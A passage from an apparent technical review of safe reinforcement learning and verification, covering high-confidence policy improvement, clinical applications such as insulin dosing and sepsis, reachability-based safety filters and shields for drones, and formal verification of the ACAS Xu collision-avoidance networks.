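The objective penalised squared deviations from the target glucose level of 108, twice as heavily below the target as above it. The safety constraint covered only the low-glucose part of the penalty, which was not allowed to rise. For comparison, the team ran a standard algorithm that used the same estimates and chose the range with the highest predicted return, without a safety test.

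In 200 trials, the standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common when it had little data, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made it more common. It sometimes changed the policy with a month of data, often with about 75 days or more, and always with five or six months. The standard algorithm also needed about 75 days of data before its error rate fell below 5%, so the safety test caused little extra delay.

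To reduce noise, the team used predictions from a second, inaccurate version of the simulator. They subtracted its prediction from each day's result and added back its average prediction for the range. Errors in this model can make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Results without the model were similar but somewhat weaker, even though the best settings according to the model would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

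The quasi-Seldonian algorithm prevented only what the team had prohibited, and both algorithms increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar. When the team prohibited that increase instead, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm correctly output "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials, because every candidate either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the return. In further tests on ten simulated adults with four different constraints, its error rate stayed well below 5%.

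The guarantee is also relative to the physician's initial range, under which the patient was hypoglycaemic 1% of the time, or about 15 minutes a day. While the algorithm collects data, the patient has to use random settings from this range, including the bad ones. The simulated patient doesn't exercise. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle that is not ready for clinical use.

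Chittepu and colleagues used the same framework to test the safety of language models. In 30 trials with δ = 10%, their algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the harm limit. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so these trials could not show whether the test would reject a harmful model. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while their method stayed within both. They warn that the guarantee could fail if people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

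### Doing no worse than the current policy

If g is the current policy's expected return minus the new one's, a Seldonian algorithm guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the new policy's expected return is no lower than the current one's. This is called safe policy improvement. The 2015 algorithm can do this repeatedly, using each approved policy to collect data for the next search. After 200 runs on the hill-climbing problem, repeated updates gave a normalised return of 0.70 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single update based on 200 runs of the initial policy.

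Each update has its own chance of error, though. The original paper stated that the probability of at least one bad update in k rounds is at most 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, also describes methods that estimate a model of the environment and limit its error. One is baseline bootstrapping, which Laroche, Trichelair and des Combes published in 2019. If an action occurs fewer than N times in the data for a given state, the new policy must choose it there with the same probability as the current policy. Suppose doctors gave 600 of 1,000 similar patients a low dose, 390 a medium dose and 10 a high dose. With N = 50, the new policy must give the high dose 1% of the time, but it can use whichever of the other two looks better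 for the remaining 99%. A larger N makes the policy safer but leaves less room for improvement. Satija, Thomas and colleagues combined this method with Seldonian constraints in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021).

Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow (2016) instead used an uncertainty set U and compared the two policies under the same model. With J for expected return, their problem is

max over π of [ min over P in U of ( J(π, P) − J(π₀, P) ) ].

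Suppose a patient may respond well or badly to treatment. The current policy returns 10 in the good case and 4 in the bad one, and a new policy returns 12 and 6. A planner that uses only the new policy's worst return, 6, cannot approve it, because the current policy might return 10. But the new policy is better by 2 in both cases, so it passes the test above.

The planner can always keep π₀, so the optimal value is never negative. If U contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, the chosen policy is at least as good as π₀ with that probability. Chow's *Safety in Sequential Decision Making* presents this as a way to transfer a policy from a simulator to the real world with a guarantee. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow proposed an approximation.

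Importance sampling fails if the current policy is a fixed rule, because the records then contain no alternative decisions. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studied such a rule in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring system advises judges on whether to require cash bail. The paper's method considers every model of the outcomes that fits the data and stated assumptions, and changes the rule only if the worst case is acceptable. With 1,891 cases, the data were too noisy to justify any change to the bail recommendations.

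### Sepsis and the limits of hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a system, the AI Clinician, to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It analysed the records of 96,000 US patients (Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*). It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 treatments in each (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). The return ranges from −100 to +100 and reflects whether the patient survives for 90 days.

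Komorowski and colleagues had to evaluate this policy on patients whom doctors had treated without it, and reported that its treatments had a higher value on average than the doctors'. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) questioned the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The developers published more details of their method the same year, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

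Few patients received the treatment that a new policy would recommend. If the policy always recommends a single treatment in each state, any patient whose doctor deviated even once gets a weight of zero. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only one patient in 1,024 matches it over all ten decisions, or about 94 of the 96,000. If they agree 30% of the time, the expected number of matches is less than one. The matching patients may also be unusual, for example mild cases in which both the doctor and the algorithm chose little treatment.

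Simulated patients can help with this problem. *PERRY* (2025) computes confidence intervals from a combination of real and generated histories. In a simulated sepsis task with 200 original histories, the intervals improved as the researchers increased the number of generated histories from 4,000 to 100,000. The intervals also held up when the researchers added noise to the generated data.

More histories don't solve hidden confounding, which occurs when factors missing from the records affect both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of the patients with identical records are frail, which a doctor can see at the bedside. A drug raises survival from 50% to 60% for frail patients and from 80% to 90% for the others. Doctors give it to 90% of frail patients and 10% of the others. In the records, 63% of treated patients survive, compared with 77% of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful,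 but treating everyone would give a survival rate of 75%, and treating nobody 65%. An algorithm that relied on importance sampling would learn to withhold the drug.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst assumes a limit on the influence of hidden factors and computes a range of possible values. If these factors could shift each survival rate by up to 12 percentage points, the ranges would be 51–75% with the drug and 65–89% without it. These ranges overlap, so the analyst should not conclude that the drug is harmful. The limit has to come from medical knowledge, because the records don't contain the hidden factors.

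The records may also be wrong about the treatment. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) lists delayed charting, documentation mistakes and administrative coding among the causes, and uses the patient's next recorded state as evidence of the treatment actually received. Recording errors matter a great deal in importance sampling because they can change a patient's weight from zero to a large number, or the reverse.

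Even a correct evaluation applies only to future patients who resemble the past ones. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh state that their guarantees assume an environment that doesn't change over time, but hospitals change their drugs, equipment and admission rules. The way researchers prepare the data can also create a distribution shift. Many studies convert hospital records into fixed time steps, although doctors make decisions at irregular intervals. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that policies trained on such data adapt poorly when the timing of decisions is unpredictable. Standard evaluation on past records with the same fixed time steps cannot detect this weakness, so a policy could look good enough for a clinical trial when it is not.

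## Keeping a learning drone inside a safe set

A statistical test of a new policy does not protect against changes in conditions after the policy passes. A drone that learns in flight has no finished policy to test, and the early versions of its policy are bad. Engineers can instead let the policy learn freely and check each action just before the drone takes it. A safety filter does this check and replaces any action that could take the drone out of its safe set.

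Safety here means never entering a failure region, such as the states in which the drone touches a wall. A drone that is 1 m from a wall and needs 2 m to stop is still outside that region, but it can no longer avoid a crash. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some choice of actions will keep the drone out of the failure region forever, as long as disturbances such as wind stay within assumed limits.

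### A game against the wind

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the safe set by treating flight as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent. Let l(x) be the margin to failure in state x, for example the distance to the wall. The controller picks actions u to keep the margin large, while the opponent picks disturbances d, within the assumed limits, to make it small. The value V(x) is the smallest margin reached from x when both sides play optimally. The safe set is the set of all states with V(x) ≥ 0.

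In discrete time, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(x′) ] },

where x′ is the next state. This resembles the robust Bellman recursion, but it keeps the lowest margin instead of adding up rewards. A program starts with V = l, as if every state outside the failure region were safe. Each update looks one step further ahead and lowers the value of states from which the opponent can force a smaller margin, until the values stop changing. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses the same recursion without an opponent. In continuous time it becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which standard programs solve on a grid of states.

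In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) assume that control and disturbance contribute separately to the motion, so the value of the game is the same whichever side responds to the other. This avoids the flaw in the 2015 CVaR algorithm, whose result depended on which side moved first.

Their filter uses the learned action when V(x) > 0. Otherwise it uses the safest action, the one that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. The learning algorithm can try anything inside the safe set, because the state changes continuously and can't leave without crossing the boundary, where V = 0 and the filter takes over. Unlike offline verification, this approach doesn't require analysing the learned network, because the proof covers the filter.

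### Braking in front of a wall

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 4 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Without wind, it stops in 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 m. A tailwind that accelerates it towards the wall at d m/s² lengthens this distance to 4²/(2(4 − d)). If the designer assumes that d never exceeds 1, the drone needs at most 2.7 m to stop. The value at speed v and distance s from the wall is V = s − v²/6, and the filter starts to brake 2.7 m from the wall.

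If the wind actually pushes at 2 m/s², the drone needs 4 m to stop. The filter applies full brakes 2.7 m from the wall, as designed, and the drone hits the wall at 2.3 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it covers only winds of up to 1 m/s².

A higher assumed limit on the wind's acceleration would have prevented the crash, but it would also have restricted the drone's movement more. With a limit of 2 m/s², the filter would start braking 4 m from the wall, twice the distance needed in calm air. With a limit of 4 m/s², the wind could cancel the braking completely, so the filter would not count any drone moving towards the wall as safe, whatever its distance.

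### Control barrier functions

Solving the game for every state is expensive. A cheaper method starts from a function h that the designer proposes, with h(x) ≥ 0 only in states outside the failure region. It is a control barrier function if, in every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some action u satisfies

min over d of [ ∇h(x) · f(x, u, d) ] ≥ −α h(x),

where f gives the rate of change of the state and α is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes under the worst disturbance. The inequality lets h fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero. Starting from h₀, its value after time t is at least h₀ exp(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

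At each moment the filter picks the action that is closest to the learned one among those that satisfy the inequality. If the motion depends linearly on the action, this is a small optimisation problem that an onboard computer can solve many times a second.

For the braking drone, h = s − v²/6 works, and the inequality reduces to

braking ≥ 4 − 3αh/v.

With α = 1 and a speed of 4 m/s, the filter requires no braking 8 m from the wall, 3 m/s² at 4 m, and the full 4 m/s² at 2.7 m. With α = 10, it does not intervene until the drone is 3.2 m from the wall, and then it brakes much more abruptly.

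Finding h is the hard part. The distance s alone does not work, because its rate of change is −v, which the brakes cannot change immediately. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *ConDR* that someone has to supply or learn a barrier function first, whereas reachability derives the safe set from the equations of motion. A valid h can also describe a much smaller set than the largest safe one.

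Fisac and colleagues also considered choosing the nearest safe action, but preferred the strongest correction. An action that barely keeps V from falling in the model may let V fall in practice if the model is slightly wrong.

### From free fall to flight

Fisac and colleagues tested their filter on small quadrotors in a room with a motion-capture system (journal version, 2019). The filter handled only vertical motion, so the state was altitude and vertical speed. Failure meant hitting the floor or the ceiling, which was 2.8 m high. The model predicted acceleration from thrust and gravity, with an unknown disturbance d(x) to cover everything else. At first the team assumed this disturbance was at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

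In the first flight, the learning algorithm started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the drone fell. Near the floor the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone stopped just above the ground. The filter kept having to intervene until, after about 40 seconds, the learned controller made the drone climb. By 60 seconds the drone was roughly following its target, which alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The drone never hit the floor. The interventions slowed the learning, because this algorithm learns from the results of its own commands and got little information while the filter was in control.

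The fixed limit of 1.5 m/s² was a guess, so in the second experiment the team replaced it with an estimate from flight data. The difference between the measured and predicted acceleration gives d at the states the drone has visited. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, extends these measurements to other states. For each state it gives a mean and a standard deviation, which is smaller near the measurements. The team used the 95% interval (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations) as the new limit and recomputed the safe set.

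This 95% applies to each state separately, so the limit can still be wrong somewhere along the flight path. However, Fisac and colleagues proved that the limit keeps the drone safe as long as it holds in all states where V equals some level between zero and the drone's current value. For example, if the tailwind exceeds 1 m/s² only within 1 m of the wall, a drone that starts to brake 3.7 m away stops 1 m short and never enters the stronger wind. The ordinary rule, however, would not brake until the drone was 2.7 m from the wall.

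### Checking the model in flight

After each measurement, the system therefore recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the limit used for the safe set. If the probability drops below a threshold, the filter switches to the safest action, even if V is still positive.

Suppose the original estimate at some state had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so the 95% limits were ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements shift the mean to 0.8 m/s² and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability that the true value lies within those limits falls from 95% to 64%. If the filter is set to trigger below 80%, this drop would trigger it.

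The drone soon needed the check in the second flight. The first 10 seconds of data produced disturbance limits that were too narrow, which made the safe set too large, so the learned model was temporarily worse than the cautious guess it had replaced. When the drone then measured disturbances close to these limits, the check kept it away from the ground until a new calculation, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a better set.

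The third experiment used a lighter drone that followed a slow up-and-down path, with an assumed disturbance of at most 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the floor that blew slightly upwards. The drone repeatedly hit the ground without the check, but with the check it detected the mismatch on the way down and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

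This success goes beyond what the team could prove. The check guarantees only that, with at least the threshold probability, the safest action keeps V from falling at the current state. Fisac and colleagues derived a stronger check for the whole flight, but their numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once. The drone also had time to react because the fan's effect grew gradually during the descent. A sudden gust close to the floor might leave no time, and the supposedly safest action is computed from the same model that has just turned out to be wrong.

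Some disturbances are unbounded. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* that Gaussian noise can eventually push a system out of any bounded set. Their filter considers only actions that are acceptable under every plausible model and selects the one closest to the learned action. However, it limits only the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps, which is a chance constraint.

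### Shields

Shielding applies the same idea to MDPs. To build a classical shield, a program starts with all states that are not failures. It deletes every state in which every available action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The shield then blocks any action that could lead outside the set. As Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) explain in *RECREG*, such shields rely on a simplified and usually pessimistic model of the environment.

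A classical shield depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so wrong probabilities cannot invalidate it. But it is very restrictive. For the cart on the ramp, it would block fast runs at any tipping rate above zero, even though fast runs are the better choice at rates of up to 5.6%.

Probabilistic shields instead allow an action if the chance of failure afterwards is below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a shield's effectiveness can depend heavily on how many steps it looks ahead. In one task, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a threshold of 5%, shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous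 road, and 40.1% of its runs ended in failure. Shields that looked at least 100 steps ahead blocked the dangerous road.

A shield that applies the same threshold at each step does not account for the risk that the agent has already taken, even with a long lookahead. *RECREG* avoids this by setting a separate limit for each step so that the limits add up to the total permitted risk.

### Shields with unknown probabilities

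A probabilistic shield also needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent rarely has. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) computes an interval for each probability from samples and treats the system as a robust MDP. The shield tracks a budget, which is the probability of failure still permitted. Each action must come with a new budget for each possible next state, and the average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

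For example, suppose the budget is 5% and an action leads to state A or state B, each with an estimated probability of 50%. Budgets of 2% for A and 8% for B average 5%, which is acceptable if the estimate is exact. But if the probability of B could be as high as 60%, the average could reach 5.6%, so the budget for B has to drop to 7%. If no permitted continuation from B meets that budget, and the budget for A can't be lowered to compensate, the shield blocks the action.

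A failure state uses up a budget of 100%. Because the average budget never rises, the probability of failure cannot exceed the initial budget. This holds for any policy that obeys the shield, including one that is still learning, provided the true probabilities lie within the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true probabilities.

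The experiments used up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, shields based on single best estimates often missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it but earned less reward, though the gap from a shield with the true probabilities shrank as the samples increased. In one version of the game Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The proof is stronger evidence than the experiments, because each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a failure limit of 5% or less.

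*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a similar shield from a fixed set of records. Brorholt and colleagues instead update their shield while the agent learns. They assume that the possible transitions are known and estimate only their probabilities. In one task, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows the results of the final policies.

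| Shield | Reward | Chance of an unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities, 100 steps ahead | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Estimated probabilities, 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Estimated probabilities, 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Estimated probabilities, 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A shield that uses the true probabilities lowers the score by about 10.5 points, which is roughly the loss from avoiding the well. Estimating the probabilities lowers it by another 11.6 points, with almost the same level of safety. Most of this second loss probably comes from conservatism, although a strict shield also keeps the agent from collecting the data that would show which actions are safe.

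To get around this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which happens on 5% of training steps. Their method therefore does not guarantee safety during training, and the final policy can also miss its safety target. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% threshold. When no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the actions that look least dangerous. The agent had gathered most of its data on a mediocre route, which made that route look safer than unexplored ones.

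Strict guarantees need a lot of data. In *RECREG*, the number of visits that suffices for each state-action pair grows with (H/ε)² × |S|, where H is the number of steps ahead, ε is the permitted error and |S| is the number of states. For 100 steps, a 1% error and 1,000 states, this is 100 billion visits per pair, before constants and logarithmic factors. The formula covers the worst case, and methods based on measured intervals can work with far fewer visits.

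Some reward is lost because learning under a shield is difficult. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with an earlier one that divides a budget among the next states, and gave both shields the true probabilities. The budget method can in theory reach the best safe policy, but it makes choosing an action much more complicated. In a grid world with bombs, it earned a reward of 19.0, compared with 26.3 for their simpler rule.

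### Beyond a few dimensions

The drone's safe set had only two dimensions. According to *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), grid methods are accurate for systems with fewer than about six dimensions and intractable above that. Givens and colleagues modeled an encounter between two aircraft on a three-dimensional grid with 81 points per dimension, or 531,441 points in total. A full quadrotor model has 13 dimensions and would need about 6 × 10²⁴ points at the same resolution.

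A method called DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that represents V. With τ as the time remaining, the training adjusts the network to reduce the error

r = ∂V/∂τ − max over u of [ min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) ]

wherever V is below l. If r ≤ 0 and V ≤ l everywhere, the network never overestimates the true value, so every state that it classifies as safe really is safe. But DeepReach penalises positive and negative errors equally. When Givens and colleagues described the aircraft encounter with six coordinates, its estimate was on the safe side in only 47% of states.

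Their method, ConDR, trains the network to keep r below −ε, which leaves a margin for error. This raised the share to 99%. The table shows how often collisions occurred when each network served as a safety filter.

| System | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 coordinates | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, 6 coordinates | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 coordinates | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
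| Quadrotor, 13 coordinates | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The aircraft faced an opponent trained to cause a collision, but all started from states that a grid calculation had shown to be safe. A perfect filter would therefore have prevented every collision in the first two rows. Both rows describe the same kind of encounter, so the extra collisions with six coordinates suggest that the larger problem was harder for the network to learn. No exact solution exists for the other two systems, and some of their collisions may have been unavoidable.

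The margin ε also protects against errors in the model. Givens and colleagues proved that the safe set remains valid if the error changes the max–min term in the equation by at most ε. In tests with the two aircraft, they made the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the model assumed. Collision rates stayed about the same until the relative error in speed reached roughly ε, and then rose. A larger margin tolerates larger errors but classifies more safe states as unsafe.

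These proofs require the condition on r to hold in every state, which no finite test can establish. If r is at most δ everywhere, the filter can restore the guarantee by intervening when V falls to δT instead of zero, where T is the time horizon. Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random states and concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that errors stay below δ in 99% of the state space. The remaining 1% could lie along the boundary of the safe set, where the filter has to be right. The experiments also used a horizon of one unit of time, so even a perfect network would have certified safety only for that long.

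Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, search directly for states that the network wrongly classifies as safe and train it further on them. Their filter had no violations in real racing trials. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a model racing car's safety filter, which takes more than 16,000 input values. The filter avoided collisions on a physical car and also worked on tracks not used in training. These trials show that learned filters can work on problems far too large for any grid, but the safe runs are evidence only for conditions like those of the trials.

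## Verifying neural networks that advise pilots: ACAS Xu

Without a safety filter, a proof of safety has to cover the learned network itself. Researchers have often attempted such proofs on a set of small networks that tell an aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Software can now prove within two minutes that one of these networks gives sensible advice in a particular kind of situation, but the same networks can still steer an aircraft into a collision.

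### From a decision process to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, derives its advice from a partially observable MDP, in which sensors give imperfect information about the state. The model penalizes both collisions and alerts. Before any flight, a program computes which advisory has the lowest expected total penalty in each state and stores the results in a table. If the penalty for a collision were 10,000 times the penalty for an alert, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the probability of a collision by more than 0.01 percentage points. Such a table makes collisions rare but does not rule them out.

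ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that its table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

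These networks are an early research prototype, so a flaw in them is not evidence of a flaw in TCAS or in a version of ACAS X that looks up its advice in a table.

### Proving a property by cases

Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A small network from Katz and colleagues' paper has one input x and two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outputs their sum. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

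Testing cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs. Considering each neuron separately shows only that the output is at most 2, since each can reach 1. But each neuron is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero), so there are four cases to check.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
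| On | On | 0 only | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 |

Within each case the network is linear, so a standard linear programming solver can check it, but 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It searches for an input that violates the property, treating each ReLU's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily be inconsistent. For example, to find an x between 0 and 1 for which the network's output is at least 0.5, it starts with every variable at zero and raises the network's output to 0.5. It then raises the first neuron's output to match, followed by that neuron's input and then x. At x = 0.5 all the variables are consistent, and the search ends without a split.

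Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs. In the earlier problem, an output above 1 would require both neurons to be positive, because neither can exceed 1, but they can't both be positive because one receives x and the other −x. The program splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

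### Which properties held

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the bearing is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the headings are almost opposite, and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, taking about 11 minutes per network.

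| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 7.8 hours |
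| Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 3.5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
| Four other properties, one network each | 4 | All held | 5 to 50 hours each |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures in the second row acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the stated property was stricter than necessary. The failure after a weak left turn was a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had also found it, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

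### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools now compete every year on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again and that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The property being checked held in 139 of these problems and failed in 47. Vibecheck, one of the three tools, came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

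Much of the leading tools' speed comes from better bounds. α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron from above and below with straight lines, instead of using a single maximum. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add to 1, which proves the property of the two-neuron network without splitting the problem into cases. The tool splits the problem only where such bounds are too loose.

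Larger networks remain difficult to verify. The tool α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems about image classifiers. Of the 60, 36 were chosen because α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds on them or failed to solve them.

The tools can also be wrong. On the main set of problems, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. Rounding is one cause of disagreement. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds when it runs the network, which can change the answer when two scores are almost equal. In the long term, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

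### Good advice with no time left

In the property about an approaching intruder, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 20 feet sideways. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. The network can therefore satisfy the property and still fail to prevent a near mid-air collision.

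Such properties are called open-loop because they concern a single run of the network. Avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves after each one, so a closed-loop proof has to cover both.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under ideal conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the unmanned aircraft follows every advisory immediately. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe in these.

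The method first rounds positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. This divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, a program calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on every rounded state in that region and keeps those where the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this step, going back one second at a time. If it runs out of states, nothing leads to that group of collisions. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system activates, it has found a complete path to a collision.

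The method runs the networks without analyzing their neurons, so it works for any architecture with few inputs. A path to a collision in the rounded system may not exist in the original, so the program replays it without rounding. If the replay is safe, the program tries a finer grid. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original.

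It found collisions in the original system within a minute. In one case, the unmanned aircraft flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advised a weak right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range so that the turn can begin earlier. Under their equations of motion, a strong right turn from the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 3,000 feet apart.

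In another, more worrying case, a fast intruder approached from behind while the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path. The network's advice turned the aircraft back into that path and caused a collision that would not have happened otherwise. In a third case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right when the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different numbers as inputs to the network.

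Many of the collisions involved a slow unmanned aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the unmanned aircraft to 1,000–1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid, the proof succeeded in 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles an hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. The search found another collision with the unmanned aircraft flying at between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof also covers only a system that rounds its inputs, not the original networks.

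Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Engineers had evaluated the original system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own ideal conditions. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When their vertical separation changed, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain no collisions. In the same-altitude collisions found by simulation, the unmanned aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

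### Pilots, sensors and turning intruders

The restricted proof assumes that the aircraft turns at once. If it does, an aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second moves about 2,560 feet sideways in the 10 seconds after a strong-turn advisory. If a remote pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the aircraft moves only 650 feet sideways in those 10 seconds, and the proof does not show that this is enough.

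Sensor error violates a different assumption, that the same state always produces the same input. Rounding on the finer grid changes each position coordinate by up to 125 feet, but always in the same way for a given state. A sensor can err in a different direction every second, so accounting for rounding does not cover sensor errors of the same size. Katz and colleagues proved for several situations that small changes in the inputs cannot alter the advisory, but each proof covers only one advisory near one point. They could prove a version for all inputs only on small networks.

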